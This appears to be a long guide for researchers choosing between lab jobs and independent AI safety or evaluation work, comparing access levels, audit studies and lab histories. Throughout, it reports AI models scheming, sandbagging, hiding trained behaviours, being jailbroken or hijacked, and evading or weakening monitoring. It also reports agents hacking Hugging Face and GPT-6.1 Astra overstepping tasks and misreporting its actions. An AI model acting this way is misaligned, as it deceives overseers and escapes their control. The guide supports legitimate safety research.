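# Starting an AI safety or evaluation project: inside a lab or independently

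## What the choice involves and the arrangements available

AI safety researchers look for ways to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, either because people misuse it or because a system acts in ways its developers never intended. Most of the systems that worry them come from a handful of companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The field calls these companies labs. A lab has the unreleased versions of its models, the records of how it trained them, and the computing power to train more. Someone with an idea for a safety project therefore has to decide early on whether to join a lab or work elsewhere with whatever the lab is willing to share.

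A safety project, in the narrow sense, tries to make models behave better or to make their failures easier to catch. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's researchers worked on scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people who built it. They wrote principles, such as a ban on covert actions (withholding or distorting information that matters to the task), and trained two of the company's models to reason about those principles before acting. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, helped stress-test the result. According to Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment*, covert actions fell roughly thirty-fold, though some serious failures remained. The models also often recognised that they were being tested, which makes the drop harder to interpret, because they may have behaved better for that reason rather than because they had become more honest.

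An evaluation project measures AI models rather than changing them, using structured tests of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. For example, the cheapest way to test whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen is a set of exam questions that a computer can mark, such as the Virology Capabilities Test from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, question sets of this kind made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Their results are easy to compare across models and years, but a model that answers virology questions well may not be able to help someone make a virus.

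Closing that gap takes more intensive methods, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes several. Domain experts can spend days working through the steps of a harmful plan with a model to see where it gives real help. In a human uplift study, researchers check whether people with the model's assistance do better than people with only existing tools, such as internet search. The tasks have to be harmless stand-ins for the dangerous ones, so researchers also have to show that the stand-ins are good proxies. A small team can run the exam questions on a public model in an afternoon, but uplift studies take far more time and money. To find out what a model could answer if it didn't refuse, testers usually want a version with the safeguards removed, and for most leading models only the lab can supply that.

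### Four questions inside one

Choosing between starting a project inside a lab and starting one independently involves four questions: who employs the team, who grants access, who pays, and who decides on publication. For a lab's own staff, the answer to all four is the lab. TIME interviewed one such employee in 2024, Tejal Patwardhan, who worked on the OpenAI team that develops the company's safety tests. A critic working only from published documents depends on the lab for none of the four. Most arrangements fall between these extremes, and each of the four answers can vary independently.

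A researcher can get the kind of model access that a lab's employees have without taking a staff job. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, did this by becoming a contractor at Anthropic. Greenblatt had already done most of a project on scheming at Redwood and wanted to rerun experiments with that access. The contract came with duties of confidentiality.

Access can range from the public version of a model to unreleased versions and internal records, and it also includes the time allowed for testing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. Several evaluation organisations have adopted a standard stating that 20 business days or more are often needed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR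 that the companies "have all the bargaining power". That seems right about access, because an outside team (researchers who are not employed by the lab whose models or practices they study) can refuse a lab's terms but cannot get an unreleased model from anyone else.

Labs pay in kind as well as in cash, so it is not always clear whether an outside project is financially independent of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as free use of its models, and that some decline it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit founded by a former OpenAI researcher, takes no fees from labs, but it uses their products without paying for all the computing power and has access to models that the public cannot see. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that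 both benefits give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

Outsiders and labs argue most about publication. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require testers to get written approval before publishing research. They also classify the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Labs have a legitimate concern, because the details that let readers judge a model's risk can also be details that competitors want, as a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. A common compromise is redaction, the removal of information from a report before publication, usually at the lab's request.

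Independence varies from project to project, so "independent" is a better description of an arrangement than of an organisation. METR's list of its 2026 work includes testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, reviewing Anthropic's risk reports in writing, and spending three weeks with a Redwood employee trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The staff and funding may have been the same for all of these projects, but what METR could see differed each time.

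More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on outsiders who work within labs. Under its terms, a meaningfully independent organisation must keep full editorial control and disclose its conflicts of interest. It must not be owned or governed by a lab, do other significant business with the labs, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Other payment is allowed. This is a sensible standard while the field is small, although a fee can still influence a team that hopes to be hired again.

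### The main arrangements

The table gives the usual answers to the four questions. Individual contracts differ, sometimes a good deal.

| Arrangement | Who employs the team | Who grants access | Who pays | Who decides on publication | A real example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab employee | The lab | The lab, through the job | The lab | The lab | Tejal Patwardhan at OpenAI, whom TIME interviewed |
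| Contractor or fellow with lab access | A home organisation, or the researcher is self-employed | The lab, for one project | The lab, the home organisation or a grant | The researcher, within the contract's confidentiality terms | Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research at Anthropic |
| Embedded evaluator | An outside organisation | The lab | The outside organisation or the lab | At best the evaluator, subject to redactions | Six METR employees at Anthropic |
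| Outside team under an agreement | An outside organisation | The lab, for a set period | The team's funders, the lab or both | The team, often after the lab's approval | Apollo Research's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Outside team using only public access | An outside organisation | Nobody; the team uses what anyone can get | The team's funders | The team | Epoch AI on the labs' biological risk tests |
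| Commercial testing firm | The firm | The lab, as client | Usually the lab | Often the lab has to approve | Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic |
| University group | The university | Nobody for public material; the lab for anything more | The university and research grants | The group, unless an access agreement limits it | Stanford's assessment of OpenAI's openness |
| Government institute | The state | The lab, by voluntary agreement | Taxpayers | The institute, within its agreement with the lab | The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.5 |

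An embedded evaluator works within a lab's offices or systems for a time while employed by an outside organization. The METR staff at Anthropic have company hardware, desks and employee-level access, meaning access to internal systems, documents and staff close to that of a lab employee doing similar work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions.

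Apollo had a more limited task with GPT-5.6 Sol. It looked for strategic deception and sabotage, compared the model with earlier ones, and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming, according to its summary in *Scheming research*. Stanford CRFM, a university research centre, used public documents to grade OpenAI's disclosures in its *OpenAI Transparency Report*. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had not clearly stated how it acquires its training data. University groups sometimes get more access. In 2023, OpenAI let a few academics fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on their own data) when the public could not.

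Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, belongs in two rows because it is a commercial firm and Anthropic plans to embed its staff. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Under the open letter's definition, the joint group would rule Accenture out.

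A single model can also be tested under several of these arrangements. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that the British and American government institutes, METR, Apollo and a company called Pattern Labs had tested its o3 model before release.

The access column matters most for someone choosing a route. Once a team leaves a lab's payroll, the lab no longer controls the team's jobs and may no longer control its budget. The lab still controls what the team can see, unless the project needs only public material. Deeper access often comes with tighter control over publication, but METR has about the deepest access of any outsider at Anthropic and also some of the strongest publication rights. Anthropic gives newer partners less of both. Reputation and bargaining seem to affect these terms at least as much as the sensitivity of the material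 does.

### Government institutes

Government institutes have so far worked mostly with labs' consent, even though a state has powers that a nonprofit lacks. The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, began building its evaluation team in November 2023. It tests models before and after release for dangerous chemical, biological and hacking abilities, for the capacity to act without human oversight, and for weak safeguards. It favours state testing because officials can draw on national security expertise that private testers lack, and because a government that runs the tests itself gets some warning of what is coming. When it published its early lessons from this work, the institute considered the science too young for any independent evaluation to certify a model as safe.

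The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July 2025 its specialists examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two new security flaws. They at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to produce an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The conditions were close to ideal for voluntary cooperation, because the outsiders had skills the lab could use and the lab had strong reasons to fix what they found.

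The UK institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method of bypassing the model's safeguards across the board. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had only the company's word that the fix worked. A researcher who joins a government institute gets public funding and the attention of officials but still depends on labs for access to models and time to test them. That could change if AI audits become mandatory, as California and dozens of countries want, according to Johnson (2026) in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*.

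### Why the question became prominent in autumn 2026

Until recently, few people outside the field cared who tested AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic and Meta have also reported models reaching beyond their test environments. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and committed the company to admitting independent evaluators permanently. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and would publish without its editorial control. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access" the same month. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The accord calls for an independent external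 auditor or evaluator at each company but creates no legal duty, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December the signatories agreed to hire those auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The agreements that labs and evaluators reached in October and November were narrower in places than the September promises, and several researchers complained about OpenAI's in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even so, outsiders now had a real option to work inside a lab while answering to someone else, which had been rare a year earlier.

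### The order of the decision

Before choosing a route, it makes sense to work out what access the project needs, since relying on a lab's training records rules out several routes and using only public models rules out none. The researcher can then weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a job inside a lab, followed by the money and people needed to start independently. Anyone leaning towards an outside team that works with labs should also look at how earlier teams have fared, to see which terms to settle in writing before the work begins. The last thing to plan is how to make the findings credible to people who trust neither the lab nor its critics.

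## Working out what access the project needs

A project needs enough access to support the claim the team wants to make. A team can test whether a public chatbot answers virology questions with access to the chatbot alone, but it has to see a company's monitoring to claim that the monitoring would catch an AI agent sabotaging the company's code. It helps to write the claim down first and ask what a sceptic would want the team to have examined. If only a lab has that material, the team will need jobs at the lab or an agreement with it.

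### What each level lets a team find out

Black-box access means being able only to send a model inputs and read its outputs. Anyone with an account has it for released models, and it is enough to study how a product treats its users. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists some advantages of black-box testing: it works whatever is inside the model, and the results reflect how the system would behave in practice.

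Limited access becomes a problem when a team wants to say what a model could do, rather than just what it did. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a released model's guardrails can hide its full abilities, and that query limits can leave too little data for a sound conclusion. Rare behaviour is especially easy to miss. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries on average, a team that samples it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing one.

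A lab can widen black-box access without exposing the model's internals. It can show testers the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It can also switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers, or supply a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. The team can then test what the model would do for someone who got past the safeguards. Without this access, testers can mistake a refusal for an inability and miss a danger. A harmful answer from an unfiltered version shows what the model knows, but reporting it as the risk from the public product is a false alarm unless the team has also tested the safeguards.

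Fine-tuning access lets a team test for abilities that a model shows only after further training. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) cites several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a language model's safety training. A team that only prompted those models could easily have called them safe. Fine-tuning tests matter most when customers can fine-tune the model or anyone can download it, because attackers can then fine-tune it too. If nobody outside the lab can retrain the model, the fine-tuned result is closer to an upper limit on the danger than to a forecast.

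Labs sometimes also share log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word of an answer. They help with the sampling problem above, since a team can calculate the chance of a particular answer without sampling until it appears.

With white-box access, a team can inspect a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activity. It can also use gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the output, to search for inputs that make the model fail. Some of these inputs look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to type. Teams without this access are more likely to miss backdoors, which are bad behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger.

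White-box access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent, which is hard to get from outputs. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect examples in which the model doesn't pander, but with white-box access, they can train a classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably can't pander on that basis. A bad classifier would also fail, so the auditor has to show that this one works.

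Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box" access to mean access to training data, code, logs, internal documents and conversations with staff. A team needs it to find out where a behaviour came from, or whether a company does what it says. The team can also avoid a false alarm by checking the training data for a test's questions, because a model that saw them during training may look more capable than it is.

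Some dangers are in the systems around the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that METR found while working inside Anthropic. Changing one configuration setting caused the company's systems to misclassify the activity of its own AI agents, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. Testing the model alone would not have revealed the flaw. METR thought it would be far from obvious to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

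### The January 2026 access levels

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't spell out what that means. *Expanding External Access*, published in January 2026, tries to fill the gap. It distinguishes access to the model, information about the model, and time, and combines them into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
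|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, versions saved during training, chain of thought and filters that testers can switch off | The model's standing instructions, broad facts about its training data, brief statements about the lab's own tests, and how well the safety filters perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and the safety filters' responses | AL1 plus the lab's testing methods in detail and non-public settings for tools | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
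| AL3 | AL2 plus full internal activity and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the testers define, and direct access to the filters | AL2 plus a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and employees' access rules | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Even the lowest level, AL1, is generous compared with actual practice. It gives evaluators 20 business days, while the outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. The paper is a little inconsistent here, since it also describes AL1 evaluators as short of time. It relies on public information about what labs grant, and it acknowledges that the European code could be read differently. According to the paper, labs could offer AL2 right away, but no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access to a closed model.

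The paper argues that deeper access makes evaluations more rigorous and easier to trust. Evaluators who can see more and have time to rerun failed tests should miss fewer dangers and overstate fewer. When a lab reports its own results, readers can't tell whether it picked the best runs or tested only the version with safeguards on. An outside team can check this if it has the lab's methods and lasting access to the same version of the model.

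The rigour argument is stronger because experiments on open-weight models support it. The trust argument works only if readers can tell a deep test from a shallow one. Casper and colleagues had already concluded that people can't interpret an audit's results unless the auditors disclose what access they had, which even a small team can do for free.

Deeper access also creates security risks. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Leaked records of successful fine-tuning attacks would help criminals. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and someone with access to gradients and internal activity might be able to reconstruct some of the weights. Evaluators who work for several labs could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

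Charnock and colleagues think labs can probably manage these risks with measures already used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised rooms. A lab can also let testers run white-box methods through an interface while the weights stay on its own servers. This seems plausible for AL2 but is more of a hope for AL3, since they say the privacy-preserving tools need to become more efficient and easier to run.

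More of one kind of access can sometimes make up for less of another. For example, a team with little time gets more out of each sample if it has log-probabilities. But a backdoor is very hard to find from outputs alone, even for a team that has all the training data. Labels for access can also mislead in a negotiation. The January paper counts ordinary fine-tuning as "grey-box" access, meaning limited access to a model's insides, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. Naming the technique in the request ("we need to fine-tune on 500 examples of our own") avoids the confusion.

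### Whether black-box access is enough

By January 2024, most of the publicly known voluntary outside audits of leading models had been black-box. Casper and colleagues argued in a paper that month that this was too little for a rigorous audit. There are so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and the results depend on their guesses. A developer who knows the tests can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. And an auditor who finds a problem learns little about its cause. Later that year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treated black-box access as the minimum and asked in which contexts an auditor needs more. That question is more useful for someone planning a project, and researchers have since tested it directly.

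Early results favoured deeper access. In a 2025 auditing game, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and challenged teams to find it. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed. In another game, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests.

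However, in a larger experiment, the best tool for finding hidden behaviours was a black-box method. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and was further trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each version and submitted ten guesses about the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second model to write many openings for a text, which the target model continued outside its usual chat format.

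White-box tools did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the versions that were easiest to audit. They made the investigator slightly worse on versions with stronger training against confessing, partly because it followed false leads. Nothing helped much on the hardest versions.

These results don't show that labs can safely keep their models closed. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025 that often used its tools badly, so a stronger model might learn more from the same white-box data. The researchers also planted the behaviours by narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops throughout training. The best black-box tools needed features that an ordinary chat window lacks, such as running the model without its chat format. A team planning to use these tools should check early whether the lab's public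 interface supports those features.

Goyal and colleagues varied access more systematically. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit, and changed how much of the target model each probe could access, how many queries it was allowed and the size of the probe itself. They scored two of the audits by AUROC. For lie detection, this is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

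The first audit tested whether a simple classifier treated two groups differently. Access to the model's internals barely helped, but more queries helped a lot. This makes sense because the audit was looking for a difference in outputs, which queries show directly.

The second tested whether a developer had secretly swapped in the model's response to a different input. A probe with access to only the final yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries. Access to the model's raw score and internal layers added about 0.19 on average.

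The third audit tried to detect lies by four open-weight language models. With 3,000 replies and no view of the models' internal layers, probes averaged 0.90. With access to the layer closest to the output, they averaged 0.92 with only 100 replies and 0.98 with 3,000. Deeper layers added almost nothing for most of the models, so a team might be able to ask a lab for one layer instead of the whole model. But the probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. Even with full access and all the data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and extra training data sometimes made the result worse.

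The first two audits used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a leading lab's models, but the general pattern probably will. Casper and colleagues were right that outputs alone aren't enough for studying hidden objectives, manipulation and anything else that may not show in them. For a question about the outputs themselves, a team is usually better off putting its effort into more and better queries than into persuading a lab to open up its model.

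### How far open-weight models can stand in for a lab's own

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so a team that uses one gets fine-tuning and white-box access without asking a lab. AuditBench and the lie-detection study both depended on this. However, open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models by finding when a public closed model first reached an open model's score on a composite of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By this method, the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

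Three months is near the optimistic end of the estimates. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported in July. Epoch also put one Chinese model, GLM 5.3, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. This suggests that public tests understate the lag, perhaps because developers can tune open models to tests they can see.

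Small teams also can't easily run the best open models. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's most powerful processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which describes a report by Mozilla. The best open model that fitted on a single processor scored 23 points below the top, a much larger drop than the headline gap. A graduate student with one processor is therefore using a model well over three months behind the best.

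The lag between open and closed models usually doesn't matter for developing a method. A technique for reading a model's internal activity doesn't need the best current model, and a technique that fails on an open model is unlikely to impress a lab. The lag matters more when the claim is that AI can't yet do something dangerous, because a closed model may already be able to do it.

Open weights also can't show what labs have but haven't released. Raschka's comparison covers only public models, and labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that, in figures OpenAI published in November 2026, an unreleased model predicts text better than GPT-6.2, the company's best public model. A downloaded model also can't show how a company uses AI internally, including which systems its agents can reach and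 who checks what they do.

The training process is mostly out of reach too. Of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla counted, none came with the full recipe for its training data, and even a full recipe would reveal little about how OpenAI or Anthropic trained their models. Differences in training can produce large differences between models. When Goyal and colleagues tried to detect lies from the text of replies alone, their probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral. A team that calibrated a lie detector on Gemma would have been overconfident about the Mistral model, and would know even less about what to expect from a closed one.

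### Five projects sorted by the access they need

The table starts with the project that needs the least access. The second column gives the minimum access needed for a worthwhile result, and the last column gives the access needed to support a more ambitious claim.

| Project | Least access that would suffice | Can an open-weight model stand in? | A stronger claim, and the access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
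| Biology-knowledge test | Public black-box access | Yes, for building the test | What the model knows when it doesn't refuse: a version without safeguards |
| Measure of how long a task models can complete | Public black-box access through a programming interface, with a large budget for queries | Only for the open models' own results | What the next model will be able to do: access before release |
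| Interpretability tool | White-box access to any capable model | Yes | That the tool works on a lab's best model: white-box access to that model |
| Change to training | The ability to fine-tune a model towards a goal the team defines | Yes, at small scale | That the change works in a lab's full training process: the lab's code, data and computing power |
| Check that a company follows its safety policy | Internal documents, logs and staff | No | That the company keeps following it: continuing access |

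The biology test is the easiest to start, but its results are also the easiest to misread. If the public model refuses half of the questions, its score depends on those refusals as well as its knowledge of biology. The team should report refusals separately and keep some questions private so that they don't end up in a future model's training data.

METR gives models tasks for which researchers know how long a skilled person needs, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In Mozilla's analysis of METR's data, current to the start of September 2026, that length was 8 to 12 hours for the best closed models. A team running this test doesn't need to see inside the model. But each attempt can run for a long time, and a model will look weaker than it is if it has poor scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and manages its work. The team therefore needs money and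 engineers more than a lab's permission.

An interpretability tool is a method for working out what is going on inside a model. Its developers need white-box access from the first day, which open-weight models provide. The developers should test the tool on several families of models and on behaviours it wasn't built for, because the lie-detection probes carried over so badly to new kinds of lies. A lab has more reason to give a team access to its own model if the team has already done this testing.

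Whether an outsider can study a change to training depends on the change. Some ideas need only new training examples, and a team can test those on a closed model if the lab offers fine-tuning as a service. Changing what the training rewards requires control over the training goal, which means AL3 access at a lab but comes with any open-weight model. If an idea concerns the earliest and most expensive stage of training, a team can try it on a small model, but only someone with a lab's computing power can find out whether it still works at full size. Among the five, this is the clearest case for taking a job inside a lab.

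The policy check needs no access to the model's weights, yet it is the hardest of the five to do from outside. With public documents alone, a team can check whether a company has published a policy and whether the wording has changed. *Silent Revision* (2026) studies undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks. To find out whether staff follow the policy, someone has to read incident reports and logs, interview the people responsible and compare their answers with what the systems do. Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments recommends that evaluators get employee-level access and that the company give reasons whenever it refuses a request. An outside researcher would usually have to be an embedded evaluator to get that access. Illinois's SB 315 may give outsiders another route to this information, since it requires large developers to hire a third party every year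 to audit their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks.

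## Starting inside a lab: what a project gains and gives up

A job at a lab gives a researcher access, computing power and expert colleagues. In exchange, the lab controls publication, how long the project lasts and, to some extent, whom the researcher may talk to. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, sums up its recommendation as "it's complicated". The charity thinks a safety role at a lab may be the most useful job some people could take, but that other jobs there could do a lot of harm.

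### What a lab can offer

Employees see new models first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) places alignment tests and close monitoring in the period when the company uses a model internally, before any customer does. If a tester finds a problem then, the company can still retrain the model or hold it back. Employees may also be able to check versions saved during training to find out when a behaviour first appeared.

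Computing power makes large experiments possible, but it also helps with small ones. A researcher who can run twenty small experiments at once finds out which ideas are wrong much sooner than someone who has to wait for a university's only free processor.

Lab staff can also learn much that the company doesn't publish, including which methods it tried and abandoned, which tests gave misleading results and how the training system works. Outsiders mostly read about successes, so they can spend months on something a lab ruled out long ago. An employee with an odd training result can also ask the person who built the system, while an outsider may never learn who that is.

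An employee's results can reach a product more directly than an outsider's. An employee can sometimes build a method into the company's systems, or take it to a manager whose job includes arguing for it. An outside team has to publish its method and hope that someone at a lab reads it, believes it and has the influence to get it adopted. This does sometimes happen. Redwood Research pioneered AI control, which aims to limit the damage a model could do even if it were trying to get round its safeguards, and labs later took up the idea.

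A lab can withhold any of these advantages from a particular project, and OpenAI's recent history contains examples of both outcomes.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that press coverage did not identify the two evaluations.

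The model had improved in other ways. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, it was less likely to give up when a task became hard. Jain described safety as involving a trade-off. The two changes may well be linked, since a model that keeps working on a hard task has more chances to overstep its instructions.

This is good evidence that testing inside a lab can change a decision. OpenAI gave up a planned product and announced this the day before its annual developer conference, an awkward time to have less to show. Jain's team already had access to the unreleased model and the attention of the people who decide on releases. An outside team could have found the same behaviour, but it would have needed to get access to the model and then get those people's attention.

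It is harder to say how much the tests mattered compared with the circumstances. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, another of its models had accessed an Australian health database, and Sam Altman had just endorsed calls for a slowdown. The same test results might have led to a different decision a year earlier. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2, by November, so the tests delayed the company only briefly.

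An earlier release points the other way. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking OpenAI why it had released the previous Astra model after acknowledging that the model would be harder to monitor and more prone to evading monitoring. Customers would have run into the flaws in GPT-6.1, whereas the flaw in the earlier model mainly made oversight harder. Two decisions are too few to establish a pattern, but someone who plans to work on oversight should ask whether a finding that a model is harder to oversee has ever delayed a release.

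### Superalignment and its computing power

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, check that it was trustworthy, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power to do the rest of the work. Part of the check was to deliberately train misaligned models and see whether the team's methods caught them.

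OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. The pledge was imprecise. A person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that nobody explained whether it meant 20% in each year, 5% in each year, or very little until the fourth year. The base was fixed at what OpenAI had in July 2023. If the pledge meant 5% of that base each year, and OpenAI's computing power doubled annually, the share would fall from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth. The announcement also said that many teams would contribute, and OpenAI later maintained that it was keeping the commitment through safety work across the company.

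Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20%, however that figure was interpreted. It got much less in the company's quarterly budget, and managers routinely rejected its requests for extra processors between budgets. Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation puts the share at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. The team did publish research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

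Most of Kahn's sources said that the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Sutskever stopped working at the company, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to win arguments about its budget. One source said instead that the shortage had existed from the start. In both accounts, the team was short of resources despite the company's public promise.

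In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". More people had left by August, including another cofounder, John Schulman (Fortune, 2024).

OpenAI described the change as integrating the group more deeply into its research. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took that possibility seriously while granting that critics had reason for doubt. The idea has some merit, because a separate safety team can end up writing papers that the people training the models ignore. But the refusals of computing power came before the reorganisation, so a new theory of how to organise safety work can't explain them. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes this as a familiar sequence in technology companies,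 in which executives back an idealistic team, lose enthusiasm, cut its funding and finally declare its work everyone's responsibility.

Even 1% of OpenAI's computing power was probably far more than most university groups could hope to get. A lab will probably have more computing power than any outside employer, but a project planned around a large share of it depends on persuading the lab to renew that share every quarter.

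### Ten people at a careless company

Superalignment had famous leaders and a public mandate. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control at Redwood Research, considers a much weaker position in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagines a lab in a great hurry whose leaders say they support safety but do little about it, and where about ten employees are seriously worried about scheming. These employees have little influence, and the company tolerates them as long as leaving them alone is easier than firing them.

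Shlegeris thinks they could still reduce the risk substantially by collecting concrete evidence of danger, putting safety measures in place, and trying to produce a model that people could more safely rely on. Their measures would have to be cheap and make almost no work for anyone else, because the company would drop anything that slowed other teams down. They could build something complicated only if their own team handled the complexity. For example, they could monitor the company's AI agents after the fact, since the engineers who use the agents could mostly carry on as before.

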